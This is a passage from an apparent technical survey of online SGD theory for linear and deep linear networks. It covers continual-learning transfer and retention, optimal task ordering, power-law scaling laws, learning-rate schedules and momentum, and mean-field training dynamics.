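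No linear student can now recover s exactly. The best one leaves a squared error of

τ² / (N_x/N_s + τ²),

which acts like label noise. For N_s = 10, N_x = 1,000 and τ² = 1, this is only 1 per cent of the starting loss, although each input contains as much noise as signal. The signal is common to all the inputs and adds up when the student combines them, while the noise largely averages out.

The noise also raises the total variance of the inputs from N_x to N_x(1 + τ²). In the example, this lowers the largest stable η from 0.0017 to 0.00095 and raises the effective rank from 10 to about 20, so learning takes roughly twice as many examples. The number of examples still scales with N_s, and starts to scale with N_x only when τ² is comparable to N_x/N_s, which is 100 here.

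Noise has a more lasting effect on the other 990 directions. The correct weights there are zero, but gradient noise keeps pushing the student's weights away from zero. At η = 0.0005, the loss after 100 examples is 1.9 per cent of its starting value. Of this, 1 percentage point is unavoidable and 0.9 comes from gradient noise. Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise contribution, but slowly, because a squared error along one of these directions already takes about 1,000 examples to fall by a factor of e at η = 0.0005, and longer at a lower rate. If the labels depended on ξ as well as on s, the student would have to learn these directions too, and the number of examples needed would again grow with N_x.

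*Factor Augmented High-Dimensional SGD* (Li, Han and Yu, 2026) studies a setting close to this one. Its inputs are a few hidden factors plus noise in every direction, and the counterpart of AᵀA must be an exact multiple of the identity. Oja's algorithm, an online form of principal component analysis, estimates the factors from the stream of examples, and SGD then trains a small model on these estimates instead of the raw inputs. One reason Li, Han and Yu give is that SGD on the raw inputs wastes computation on noisy directions. For a linear student with strong factors, the calculation above suggests that the saving in examples is modest, about a factor of 1 + τ². The saving in parameters is much larger. The comparison could differ for a nonlinear model.

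### What one task does to another

Hiratani introduced the hidden variables to study *continual learning*, in which a network learns one task after another. Training on a new task often destroys what the network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Two tasks can resemble each other in their inputs or in what the network has to do with their inputs. The model separates these two kinds of similarity by giving each task its own A and B. The feature similarity ρ_a is the correlation between the entries of A₁ and A₂, and the readout similarity ρ_b is the same correlation for B₁ and B₂.

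In the limit, A₁ᵀA₂ ≈ ρ_a(N_x/N_s) I, and the results follow in a few lines. A student that starts at zero and learns the first task ends with weights (N_s/N_x)A₁b₁. On an input from the second task, these weights produce the output ρ_a b₁·s, while the correct label is b₂·s. The squared error is

|b₂ − ρ_a b₁|² = 1 − 2ρ_aρ_b + ρ_a².

An untrained student would have an error of 1. Hiratani defines *transfer* as the reduction in the error on task 2 that comes from learning task 1:

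transfer = ρ_a(2ρ_b − ρ_a).

Training on the second task then changes the weights only within the directions that A₂ spans. Afterwards, the student's output on an input from the first task is (1 − ρ_a²)b₁·s + ρ_a b₂·s, where it should be b₁·s. *Retention* is 1 minus the resulting error:

retention = 1 − ρ_a²(ρ_a² − 2ρ_aρ_b + 1).

A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than an untrained student, and a negative value is worse than that.

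If the two tasks have the same features but mostly different readouts, (ρ_a, ρ_b) = (1, 0.3), transfer and retention are both −0.4, because the student detects the features but produces the wrong output from them. If the features differ and the readout is the same, (0.3, 1), transfer is 0.51 and retention is 0.96. Similar features are therefore harmful when the readouts differ, even though both the features and the readouts are positively correlated across tasks. For a given ρ_b, transfer is highest at ρ_a = ρ_b and becomes negative once ρ_a exceeds 2ρ_b.

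Hiratani derives these formulas for gradient flow. Because the labels are noiseless, they also hold for online SGD at any stable learning rate, provided training on each task converges. Like gradient flow, SGD moves the weights only along directions that A₂ spans, and only one point it can reach this way has zero loss.

The route to that point does depend on the learning rate. Write D for the loss on task 2 when training on it begins, and r for the factor by which each example multiplies that loss. The isotropic recursion then gives the expected error on task 1 after t examples of task 2:

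ρ_a² D [1 − 2(1 − η′)ᵗ + rᵗ].

At the fastest rate, r equals 1 − η′, so the error on task 1 rises in exact proportion to the fall in the loss on task 2. With similarities of (1, 0.3), D is 1.4, and the error on task 1 is 0.7 when the loss on task 2 has halved, compared with only 0.12 at a very small learning rate. Gradient noise moves the weights further for the same improvement on task 2. The advantage of small steps disappears if training continues to convergence.

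The limit can also fail badly here. For two tasks with unrelated features, the formula gives zero transfer, but the exact average, from the known mean of an inverse Wishart matrix, is −N_s/(N_x − N_s − 1). With 30 hidden variables and 3,000 inputs, the sizes in Hiratani's simulations, this is −0.01. Those simulations agreed well with the formulas. With 500 hidden variables and 1,000 inputs it is −1.0, so learning the first task doubles the error on an unrelated second one.

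When tasks are very similar, N_s/N_x may need to be even smaller. Hiratani shows that penalising changes to the student's outputs for the first task (weight regularisation in the Fisher information metric) keeps retention near 1, with an error of order N_s/(N_x(1 − ρ_a²)). This expression is about 0.1 when N_s/N_x = 0.01 and ρ_a = 0.95.

### A test on handwritten digits

To test the predictions outside the linear model, Hiratani trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,500 rectified linear units on MNIST. The hidden variables were the four binary digits of the number in the image, so a 9 became (1, 0, 0, 1), and a random matrix mapped these to ten target outputs. Permuting some pixels between tasks lowered the feature similarity, and redrawing some entries of the matrix lowered the readout similarity.

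The signs of transfer and retention matched the predictions. With the same images and a new readout, both were negative. With fully permuted pixels and the same readout, retention was high and transfer was about zero. The formula also predicts that, when the readouts match, retention is lowest (0.94) at an intermediate feature similarity (ρ_a = 0.5). The network showed this dip after 10 passes through the second task, but not after 100.

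The experiment supports the qualitative picture more than the formulas, because pixels are not linear functions of four binary digits, a hidden layer can adapt its features to each task, and the network saw the same images many times. Hiratani also notes that a diagonal version of the Fisher penalty, which takes less computation, worked much better in the network than in the linear theory, possibly because few hidden units were active at once. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, have since developed a theory of forgetting for deep, wide networks.

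### The order of several tasks

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, extend the calculation to P tasks. Let C be the P × P matrix of feature similarities, with the tasks in the order of training, and let U be the part of C above the diagonal. C_out is the matrix of readout similarities. The total error on all tasks at the end of training is

‖C_out^½ (I + U)⁻¹ Uᵀ‖²,

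where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For two tasks this reduces to the error in the retention formula. Reordering the tasks changes which similarities lie above the diagonal, so the order affects the result.

Suppose three tasks, A, B and C, share a readout, and their features form a chain in which A and B have a similarity of 0.5, as do B and C, while A and C have 0.25. Training in the order A, B, C leaves a total error of 0.20, while the order A, C, B leaves 0.07, about a third as much.

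The better order follows both rules that Li and Hiratani derive by perturbing a set of equally similar tasks: the most typical task (here B) should come last, and consecutive tasks should be as dissimilar as possible. The derivation assumes that tasks are positively correlated on average, and the second rule also requires a sufficiently long sequence. For a chain of five tasks, the worst order left about seven times as much error as the best.

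Li and Hiratani then tested the rules on image classification with Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They estimated the similarity of two tasks by training a network on one and measuring its error on the other. Orders that ended with the most typical task gave higher average accuracy than reversed or random orders, in both fully connected and convolutional networks. Orders that kept similar tasks apart also did better than orders that placed them together.

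The condition on the dimensions is also stricter with several tasks. Each task occupies N_s directions, so P tasks occupy up to PN_s, and the formula requires P ≪ N_x/N_s. With 30 hidden variables per task and 3,000 input dimensions, P must be well below 100.

### When the hidden dimension grows with the inputs

The *hidden manifold model* also generates inputs and labels from hidden variables, but the number of hidden variables D and the input dimension N go to infinity with D/N fixed. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020) multiply the hidden variables by a fixed matrix and apply a nonlinear function to each of the N results, so the inputs lie on a curved D-dimensional surface. A two-layer teacher computes the labels from the hidden variables, and a two-layer student learns by one-pass SGD.

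In this limit, the weighted sums that enter the hidden units are Gaussian even though the inputs are not, so a closed set of equations again gives the test error at every point in training. Goldt and colleagues solved these equations and found that the error grows with D.

If the nonlinearity f has mean zero, each input behaves like a linear function of the hidden variables plus independent noise, as in x = As + ξ. The linear part has variance ⟨u f(u)⟩², where u is a standard Gaussian, and the noise has the rest of the variance of f(u). If f is the sign function, the two variances are 0.64 and 0.36, so τ² is 0.57 relative to the signal.

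This equivalence requires D to be large. With ten hidden variables and thousands of inputs, the nonlinear parts of different inputs are noticeably correlated, so treating them as independent noise would be wrong. The student can combine these parts to learn some nonlinear functions of s.

The low intrinsic dimension of real images does not justify the limit N_x ≫ N_s for a linear student. Goldt and colleagues cite estimates of about 14 intrinsic dimensions for MNIST, which has 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values, giving ratios of 0.018 and 0.011. These estimates come from distances between neighbouring images, and they count the dimensions of a curved surface. Such a surface can bend through many more directions than it has dimensions, and the variances along those directions, which affect how a linear student learns, can be very unequal.

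The eigenvalues of the input covariance are a better test. If Hiratani's assumptions hold, the largest N_s eigenvalues are similar in size, and the rest drop sharply to zero or to a flat noise level. If the eigenvalues instead decline gradually, no single N_s describes the data, and the learning curve depends on the whole spectrum.

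## Power-law spectra and the shape of the learning curve

For images, audio and text, the eigenvalues of the feature covariance tend to decline smoothly, roughly as a power of their rank. Such data usually differ from both isotropic inputs, which vary equally in every direction, and inputs driven by a few hidden variables, which vary in only N_s directions. The power-law decline changes the shape of the learning curve, and the curve's slope then depends on two exponents, one for the inputs and one for the task.

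### Exponential and power-law curves

Bordelon and Pehlevan write these exponents as

λ_k ~ k^(−b) and λ_k v_k² ~ k^(−a).

The second quantity is the share of the starting loss that lies along direction k. The starting loss is finite if a > 1. If b > 1, the total variance is finite and adding weak features hardly changes the largest stable learning rate.

The table compares a student with 100 isotropic inputs to one with an unlimited number of features, where a = 2 and b = 1.5. Both students use η = 0.01 and noiseless labels.

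| Examples | Loss relative to the start, isotropic | Loss relative to the start, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.016 |

The two students have the same loss after 100 examples, and then their losses diverge. With isotropic inputs, each halving of the loss takes the same number of further examples, about 70 here, and that number grows in proportion to N. With power-law features, each halving multiplies the total number of examples by the same factor, and N hardly matters. The isotropic curve is therefore exponential, which is straight when only the loss axis is logarithmic, while the other is a power law, which is straight when both axes are. Bordelon and Pehlevan found power-law curves for random nonlinear features of handwritten digits.

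### Where the exponent comes from

At small learning rates, the matrix formula for the expected loss reduces to gradient descent on the average loss:

L(t) ≈ the sum over k of k^(−a) exp(−2ηt k^(−b)).

The exponential is close to 0 where 2ηλ_k t is well above 1, and the student has learned those directions. It is close to 1 where 2ηλ_k t is well below 1. The boundary lies at rank

k* = (2ηt)^(1/b).

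The loss is roughly the part of the target beyond that rank. Summing k^(−a) over all k above k* gives about k*^(−(a−1))/(a − 1), so

L(t) ~ t^(−(a−1)/b).

Bordelon and Pehlevan reach this exponent by finding the direction that contributes most to the loss at time t and approximating the sum around it. Replacing the sum with an integral also gives the constant:

L(t) ≈ (1/b) Γ((a−1)/b) (2ηt)^(−(a−1)/b),

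where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers.

For a = 2 and b = 1.5, L ≈ 0.90 (2ηt)^(−2/3), so halving the loss takes 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as many examples. With η = 0.01, the loss is 0.026 after 10,000 examples, when the student has learned about 34 directions. The loss falls to 0.013 after 28,000 examples and 0.0066 after 80,000.

Increasing a speeds up learning because less of the target lies in the tail, while increasing b slows it down because the tail directions have less variance and take longer to learn. With a = 2 and b = 3, each halving of the error takes eight times as many examples.

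### When gradient noise changes the exponent

This derivation leaves out gradient noise, which the Volterra equation includes. If the loss changes slowly compared with the kernel's memory, the accumulated noise is about h times the current loss, where h is the area under the kernel. The loss is then about 1/(1 − h) times its value at a small learning rate, which raises the curve without changing its slope.

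Noise can also change the slope. Each update adds about η²λ_k L to the mean squared weight error along direction k. Early in training L is large, so these additions leave every direction with an error proportional to λ_k, even where the teacher has almost no weight. Their contribution to the loss is proportional to λ_k², or k^(−2b). The student has to remove this error just as it would learn a target with a = 2b, and the loss from it falls with exponent

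(2b − 1)/b = 2 − 1/b.

If a < 2b, the remaining error in the target falls more slowly than the noise term, and the exponent is still (a − 1)/b. If a > 2b, the noise term falls more slowly and sets the exponent. For a = 4 and b = 1.5, gradient descent without noise would give an exponent of 2, while online SGD gives 1.33. A lower learning rate reduces the size of the noise term but not its exponent. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same noise exponent.

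### How long the power law lasts

A real student has finitely many inputs, so its power law must end. Worschech and Rosenow (2025) calculate when this happens in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*. Their linear student learns from Gaussian inputs with eigenvalues proportional to k^(−b), scaled to an average of 1. The teacher's weights are random, with no preferred direction, so the task powers are equal on average, which gives a = b and an exponent of (b − 1)/b.

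The large-N equations can be solved using the order parameters w·Σˡw* and w·Σˡw. The equation for each power l involves the next power, l+1. If the covariance matrix Σ has n distinct eigenvalues λ_k, it satisfies a polynomial equation of degree n (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem), so Σⁿ can be written in terms of lower powers and the system closes. The expected loss is then a sum of n decaying exponentials. At small learning rates η, their decay rates are 2ηλ_k per example. At larger learning rates, gradient noise shifts these rates, and the solution has to be computed numerically.

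The small-rate solution has three regimes:

- Before about 1/(2ηλ₁) examples, the student has learned almost nothing.
- The loss then follows the power law.
- After about N^b/(2ηλ₁) examples, the student has started to learn even the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, and the rest of the decay is exponential.

The curve bends away from the power law well before the third regime. Worschech and Rosenow end the power-law window where the deviation reaches about 10 per cent, which happens at

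t = [sΓ(s)/10]^(1/s) × N^b/(2ηλ₁), with s = (b − 1)/b.

For 1,024 inputs and b = 2, the window ends at about 8,200 times the number of examples at which it starts. (The windows printed beside their simulations are much longer than the formula gives. For 256 inputs and b = 1.75, the printed window ends at 12,850 examples per input instead of about 220. By then the small-rate loss is only about half of what the power law predicts.)

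The window shrinks quickly as b approaches 1. Worschech and Rosenow estimate b ≈ 1.3 for 1,024 pixel values from CIFAR-5M, a large set of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. For this b and N, the formula leaves no window, because the missing tail beyond N lowers the curve by more than 10 per cent at the start. A straight line fitted to such a curve would give too steep an exponent, so it would be better to put the measured eigenvalues directly into the sum.

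In Worschech and Rosenow's plots, the exact solution of their equations lies above the small-rate approximation, and the gap widens as the learning rate rises. The factor 1/(1 − h) gives the size of this gap inside the power-law window. In their normalisation, h = γ/2, where γ = ηN. Their equations and the Volterra equation both omit the Λ² term, so the last column of the table instead uses h from the exact finite-N recursion, for 128 inputs with b = 2.

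| γ | Loss relative to the small-rate approximation, large-N equations | The same, finite-N recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 2 | barely stable |

At γ = 1, the step along the first eigenvector is ηλ₁ = 0.61, almost exactly the stability limit for this spectrum. The large-N equations predict a loss only twice its value at a small learning rate, but the expected loss is actually close to diverging.

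### A second law for the number of trained parameters

Training longer cannot lower the loss indefinitely if the student can change only some of its weights. Worschech and Rosenow train only the weights along the N_l eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and keep the other weights at their random starting values. The final loss is the untrained part of the sum, which for N_l well below N falls as

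N_l^(−(b−1)).

This exponent is b times the one for training examples. For b = 2, doubling the number of trained weights halves the final loss, while doubling the number of examples divides the loss by only √2. For a general target, the same reasoning gives a final loss that scales as N_l^(−(a−1)).

The law requires N_l to be far below N. With 256 inputs and b = 2, the final loss is 0.97 per cent of its starting value for 50 trained weights and 0.37 per cent for 100, a ratio of 2.6, where the law predicts 2. Training weights that do not line up with the eigenvectors gives a higher final loss, but the exponent is the same in Worschech and Rosenow's calculations. They also trained the student on CIFAR-5M images with labels from a random linear teacher, and the curves matched the prediction from the measured spectrum. This match confirms the treatment of the inputs but not of real labels, whose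 task powers need not be equal.

### Model size, data and compute together

Real models do not know which directions have the most variance. Paquette and colleagues therefore pass the inputs through a fixed random matrix that produces d features, and train one weight per feature by one-pass SGD. The inputs have a power-law spectrum and the labels come from a noiseless linear teacher. Up to constant factors, the expected loss for b > 1 is the sum of four terms:

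- The part of the target that the student has not yet learned, t^(−(a−1)/b).
- The part that d random features cannot represent, d^(−(a−1)) or d^(−b), whichever is larger.
- A term from the random projection, d^(−1) t^(−(1−1/b)), which appears when a > b + 1. The projection mixes many weak input directions into the features, and the student removes the resulting error slowly.
- The gradient noise, t^(−(2−1/b)).

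Training uses roughly one unit of compute per weight per example, so with one example per update, training d weights for t updates takes C = dt. For a fixed C, a larger model trains on fewer examples. The best size is the one at which the two largest terms in the loss are equal, and substituting it gives the loss as a function of compute alone.

| Target, for b > 1 | Best model size | Loss at that size |
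|---|---|---|
| a < b + 1 | C^(1/(b+1)) | C^(−(a−1)/(b+1)) |
| b + 1 < a < 2b | C^((a−b)/a) | C^(−(a−1)/a) |
| a > 2b | C^(1/2) | C^(−(1−1/(2b))) |

For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the first row applies and the loss falls as C^(−0.4). With ten times the compute, the best choice is a model 2.5 times as large trained on four times as many examples, which lowers the loss by a factor of 2.5. When the second row applies, it is better to stop training once the slow projection term begins to dominate the loss and to use further compute for a larger model.

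Gradient noise changes the compute exponent only in the last row, where the target is easy relative to the inputs. (It can also matter for b < 1, where the stable learning rate shrinks as the number of inputs grows.) In the last row, the best model size and number of examples grow at the same rate. Paquette and colleagues point out that this matches the Chinchilla rule, an empirical finding for language models. The agreement is suggestive, but it does not show that language models follow the rule because of gradient noise.

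Paquette and colleagues simulated models with 200 to 12,800 parameters on the boundary between the last two rows. The loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.648, against a predicted 0.643. Two ways of fitting the growth of the best model size with compute gave exponents of 0.508 and 0.525, against a predicted 0.5. They suggest that about 1,000 parameters are enough to measure the loss exponent to within 0.05. But near the boundaries between regimes, the slope can take an extremely long time to settle, so a line that looks straight over a few orders of magnitude of compute may still have the wrong slope.

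### Exact formulas and matching bounds

The exponent (a − 1)/b comes from an exact formula for the expected loss. The derivation makes only two approximations, assuming a small learning rate and replacing a sum with an integral, and the error from each can be calculated. The exponents of Worschech and Rosenow have the same basis.

To derive the laws for random projections, Paquette and colleagues start with an exact Volterra equation for the expected loss, given the projection matrix. They then replace the random spectrum of the projected inputs with a deterministic approximation from random-matrix theory, and prove upper and lower bounds on the solution that match up to constant factors. They did not prove that the approximation is accurate enough for this model, but the loss curves it predicts agree closely with simulated training. Worschech and Rosenow note that Lin and colleagues also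 derived upper and lower bounds for one-pass SGD, with power laws in the number of parameters and the size of the data set.

Matching upper and lower bounds determine the slope of the learning curve on a log-log plot, but not its height. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exact formula predicts a loss of 0.026 after 10,000 examples at η = 0.01. Bounds with unspecified constants would be equally consistent with a loss of 0.01 or 0.1. They can show how the best model size grows with compute, but not the best size for a given compute budget.

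### Label noise and the learning-rate schedule

Noisy labels lower the exponent further at a constant learning rate. Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, extend the exact recursion to learning rates and batch sizes that change during training. If a run of T examples uses the same η throughout, the final excess loss scales as

(ηT)^(−(a−1)/b) + ησ².

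Balancing the two terms gives η ~ T^(−(a−1)/(a−1+b)), and the excess loss falls with the same exponent. Features the model leaves out have the same effect as label noise, so this trade-off also arises with clean labels if the model is too small.

A schedule that depends on T does better. Bordelon and Mori use optimal control theory to find the best one, which gives an exponent of (a − 1)/max(a, b). If a > b, the best learning rate is proportional to T^(b/a−1) (1 − t/T)^(2b−1), so it falls throughout the run. If a < b, the best schedule keeps the learning rate at the highest stable value for most of the run and lowers it only near the end, over a fraction of the run that shrinks as T grows.

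For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the results are:

| Labels and learning rate | Exponent | Examples needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| noiseless, constant | 0.67 | 2.8 times as many |
| noisy, best constant rate for each T | 0.40 | 5.7 times as many |
| noisy, best schedule | 0.50 | 4 times as many |

If a < b, the best schedule restores the noiseless exponent (a − 1)/b, so label noise does not affect the slope. A learning rate that falls as a fixed power of t does no better than the best constant rate, even when the power is tuned. These exponents are derived using a continuous-time approximation. Bordelon and Mori checked them by optimising the schedule numerically with the exact recursion for 500 features, and the fitted exponents matched.

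### Momentum that grows with the run

Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) show in *Dimension-Adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* that ordinary momentum, with a constant memory, has the same exponents as plain SGD in the random-projection model. With the common momentum coefficient of 0.9, each update draws on about the last ten gradients, which affects the loss in the same way as a learning rate ten times larger. If a student already uses the largest stable learning rate, adding momentum does not make its log-log learning curve steeper.

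Their alternative, dimension-adapted Nesterov acceleration (DANA), lets the memory grow in proportion to t. The longer memory accumulates more gradient noise, so the step size for the momentum term must be small. One version sets this step size to about 1/d for the whole run, so momentum has no visible effect until t reaches about d. The other version replaces d with the number of directions learned so far, about t^(1/b), so its step size falls as t^(−1/b).

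The loss under the second version follows the same formula as before, with a faster clock. Progress grows as the square of the accumulated square root of the momentum step size, which is

(∫ s^(−1/(2b)) ds)² ~ t^(2−1/b),

where plain SGD makes progress in proportion to t. Every exponent in t is therefore multiplied by 2 − 1/b. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent rises from 0.67 to 0.89, and halving the loss takes 2.2 times as many examples instead of 2.8. With the best model size, the loss falls as C^(−0.47) instead of C^(−0.4).

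The number of updates needed to reach the limit set by model size scales as d^b for SGD, d^((b+1)/2) for the first version of DANA and d^(b²/(2b−1)) for the second. For d = 1,000 and b = 1.5, these are about 32,000, 5,600 and 2,400, up to constant factors. DANA's advantage disappears once the student reaches that limit. For b < 1, Ferbach and colleagues found no improvement over SGD and did not determine whether one is possible.

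The proofs use simplified differential equations and the same random-matrix approximation as the laws for SGD. In simulations with up to 12,800 parameters, the compute exponents of the loss were within 0.09 of the theory, and those of the best model size within 0.13. Errors of up to 0.09 are too large for these fits alone to confirm a gain as small as the 0.07 in the example above. Direct comparisons of the loss curves, which are better evidence, show DANA increasingly outperforming SGD as models grow.

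Ferbach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on web text. They varied the power κ with which the momentum step size falls. Training diverged for κ below 0.6, improved on the compute exponent of SGD between 0.6 and 0.9, and matched SGD from 1.0 upwards. The best value, 0.7, would correspond to b ≈ 1.4 in the linear model. Nobody has measured b independently for these networks, so the match is only qualitative. The practical advice is to try several values of κ and keep the smallest one that converges.

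The theory of DANA assumes noiseless labels. Bordelon and Mori find that, when a < b, a tuned momentum schedule also improves the exponent for noisy labels.

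## Linear networks with several trained layers

A network with two or more linear layers still computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Its excess loss is still the sum of λ_k d_k², where d_k is now the error in the product of the layers' weight matrices. Training is harder to analyse because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other layers, and the exact recursion for one layer no longer closes.

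### A product of two weights

The smallest example has one standard Gaussian input x and a student that predicts uvx, where u and v are both trainable. The teacher's weight is w* and the labels are noiseless. Write δ = uv − w* for the error in the product. One update of online SGD is

u ← u − ηvx²δ, v ← v − ηux²δ.

Squaring the new product error and averaging over x gives

⟨δ′²⟩ = δ² [1 − 2ηs + 3η²(s² + 2uvδ) − 30η³uvδs + 105η⁴u²v²δ²], with s = u² + v².

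For a one-layer student, the bracket is the constant 1 − 2η + 3η². Here it depends on the weights, so the average over a second example requires ⟨δ²s⟩ and several other averages, whose equations contain averages of still higher degree. The weights after each update are cubic polynomials in the weights before it. Since the loss has degree 4, the expected loss after t examples is a polynomial of degree 4·3ᵗ in the initial weights. The degree is 12 after one example and 236,196 after ten, while for one layer it stays at 2.

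The expected loss also stops being useful. With w* = 1, u = v = 0.1 and η = 0.01, it exceeds 10^6,000 after nine examples. This is due to runs with a total probability of about 10^−9,000, in which the first input is so large that the weights diverge. In a typical run, the weights have barely changed by then. Theories of deeper networks therefore describe typical runs in high dimensions, or training in infinitely small steps.

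### The slow start

When η is small, a student that starts with u = v > 0 keeps the two weights equal, and the product p = uv follows a logistic curve:

p = w* / (1 + (w*/p₀ − 1) exp(−2w*ηt)),

where p₀ is the initial product. The table gives the excess loss for w* = 1 and η = 0.01 in this small-step approximation.

| Examples | One layer, starting at 0 | Two layers, u = v = 0.1 | Two layers, u = v = 0.01 |
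|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 | 0.59 |
| 600 | 0.000006 | 0.0000004 | 0.003 |

The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so two small weights change slowly. Making both ten times smaller delays learning by another 230 examples. The delay grows only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, and learning is fast once it starts. By 600 examples, the student that started at 0.1 has overtaken the one-layer student, because s has reached 2 and doubled the speed of learning.

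The largest stable learning rate now depends on the weights as well as the inputs. Near a solution, the bracket reduces to 1 − 2ηs + 3η²s², so small errors shrink on average only if η < 2/(3s). The limit is 0.33 at u = v = 1 but 0.0067 at u = 10 and v = 0.1, although both students compute the same function.

Online SGD and gradient flow differ in which of these solutions they reach. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant. Each SGD update multiplies it by 1 − η²x²e², where e is the student's error on the example, so small SGD steps gradually bring the two weights closer in magnitude and lower s. With noisy labels, this continues after the loss has settled. For η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, u² − v² shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in about 10,000 examples.

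A network with several outputs can learn each direction of the target on its own S-shaped curve. The loss then falls in steps separated by plateaus, where the weights pass close to saddle points. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modelled SGD as a continuous-time random process. If the layers start aligned and equally strong, the process splits into one equation for each direction. They conclude that gradient noise does not fundamentally alter the sequence of steps. Their model supports this for small learning rates, but gives little evidence about learning rates near the stability limit.

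### Mean-field theory for deep networks

*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) gives a theory for networks of any fixed depth that start from random weights of ordinary size. For online training, the batch size m, the hidden-layer width H and the input dimension N all go to infinity with m/N and H/N fixed. The number of updates stays finite, because each update already uses a number of examples proportional to N.

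For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the gradient of a fresh batch along each input equals the true weight error plus independent Gaussian noise. A single-layer student would then follow

L_{t+1} = (1 − η)² L_t + η²(N/m)(L_t + σ²).

This is the exact recursion for batches with N + 1 replaced by N. For deeper networks, the theory needs two families of functions that link different times in training.

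A *correlation function* measures how similar a layer's signals are at two steps, by averaging the product of the two signals over the layer's units. When the signal is the error in the network's effective weights, its correlation with itself at a single step is the excess loss. A *response function* measures how much a small change to a signal at one step changes a signal at a later step. The calculation must include response functions because every forward and backward pass reuses the same random initial weights, so a change at one step affects later ones.

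As the dimensions grow, the individual units of a layer behave like independent copies of one random process, which is Gaussian noise plus a weighted sum over the process's own past, with weights given by the correlation and response functions. Averaging over the process must reproduce these functions, which closes the equations. A finite number of functions of two times then replaces the endless list of moments. Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the equations with a path-integral method from physics and check the results against simulations. The method gives no bound on the error at finite size.

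The theory splits the excess loss into three parts:

- **Bias** is the loss that would remain after averaging the outputs of many networks, each with its own initial weights and training data.
- **Limited-width variance** comes from the random initial weights and has a prefactor proportional to N/H.
- **Limited-data variance** comes from the random examples. Its prefactor is N/m for online training and N/P for a fixed set of P examples.

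In a single-layer network, the data term can make up almost all of the loss. With m = N, η = 0.5 and noiseless labels, each update halves the loss, so 3.1 per cent of the initial loss remains after five updates. The bias falls by a factor of four per update, to 0.1 per cent, so averaging many students trained on different examples would remove almost all of the remaining loss. In a deep network, the two terms are harder to separate, because a small width also slows the decay of the bias, and averaging networks does not undo that.

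Reusing the data adds two effects to the equations that are absent in online training. The gradient noise becomes correlated across steps because it comes from the same examples, and an additional response function describes how the network's earlier fitting affects its current training errors. This function produces a growing gap between training and test loss. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's results for online SGD, increasing the width or batch size always improved the loss. Small batches slowed training but left no permanent error as long as training was stable, although noisy labels would leave one at a constant learning rate, as they do with one layer.

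### Width and learning-rate transfer

Tuning a learning rate on a small network takes little compute, but it is useful only if the same rate also suits a large one. This depends on the parameterisation, which is the rule for scaling outputs and learning rates with width. In the theory, a single number g sets the richness of training. The network's output is divided by g and the learning rate for the weights is multiplied by g², so the initial speed of learning is the same for every g, but the hidden layers change more when g is large.

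In the maximal-update parameterisation (µP), g stays constant as the width H grows. Wider networks then learn faster, and the best learning rate stays nearly the same. In the neural-tangent parameterisation (NTK), g shrinks as 1/√H, so wider networks train more lazily and can learn more slowly at a given learning rate. Their best learning rate rises with width until the network is close to a fixed-feature model.

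Bordelon and Pehlevan use a rough argument about gradient size to estimate that, for very rich training, the largest usable learning rate in NTK grows as H^(1−1/ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers. With four hidden layers, a network 16 times as wide would need a learning rate about eight times as large.

A similar rule applies to depth in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input. When the size of the corrections shrank as one over the square root of the depth, the best learning rate barely changed with depth. Without this scaling, it changed by several orders of magnitude over the depths tested. Since these networks are linear in the data, learning-rate transfer does not require a nonlinear activation function.

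### Faster power laws

Rich training can also change the slope of a power-law learning curve. As before, let the eigenvalues fall as k^(−b) and the target's share of the loss as k^(−a). At a small learning rate, one layer gives the exponent q = (a − 1)/b. With two trained layers and a large width, Bordelon and Pehlevan find

2q/(1 + q) if q < 1, and q otherwise.

When q < 1, the sum of the teacher's squared weights diverges, so the student's weights keep growing as it learns more directions. Larger weights in one layer speed up learning in the other. Let τ be the training time that a one-layer student would need to reach the loss that a two-layer student reaches at time t. The squared length of the learned weights grows as τ^(1−q). If the two layers have matched size, the speed of learning is proportional to the length, so dτ/dt ~ τ^((1−q)/2) and therefore τ ~ t^(2/(1+q)). Since the loss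 falls as τ^(−q), it falls as t^(−2q/(1+q)) in the two-layer network.

For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent rises from 0.67 to 0.8, so halving the loss takes 2.4 times as many examples instead of 2.8. If q is above 1, the weights approach a finite length and the speed of learning levels off, so depth changes the height of the curve but not its slope.

Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the same exponent for deeper networks, and it fits their simulations well, but their derivation assumes that g is small. Once the weights have grown far beyond their initial size, the gradient for one layer contains the product of all the other layers. The argument above then gives an exponent of Dq/(1 + (D − 1)q) for D trained layers, which is 0.91 for five layers in the same example. The exponent may therefore depend on depth very late in training.

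For power-law inputs, the mean-field equations are only approximate because a few strong directions matter at any N, but they start to be accurate at widths and batch sizes of about 16.

### Diagonal linear networks

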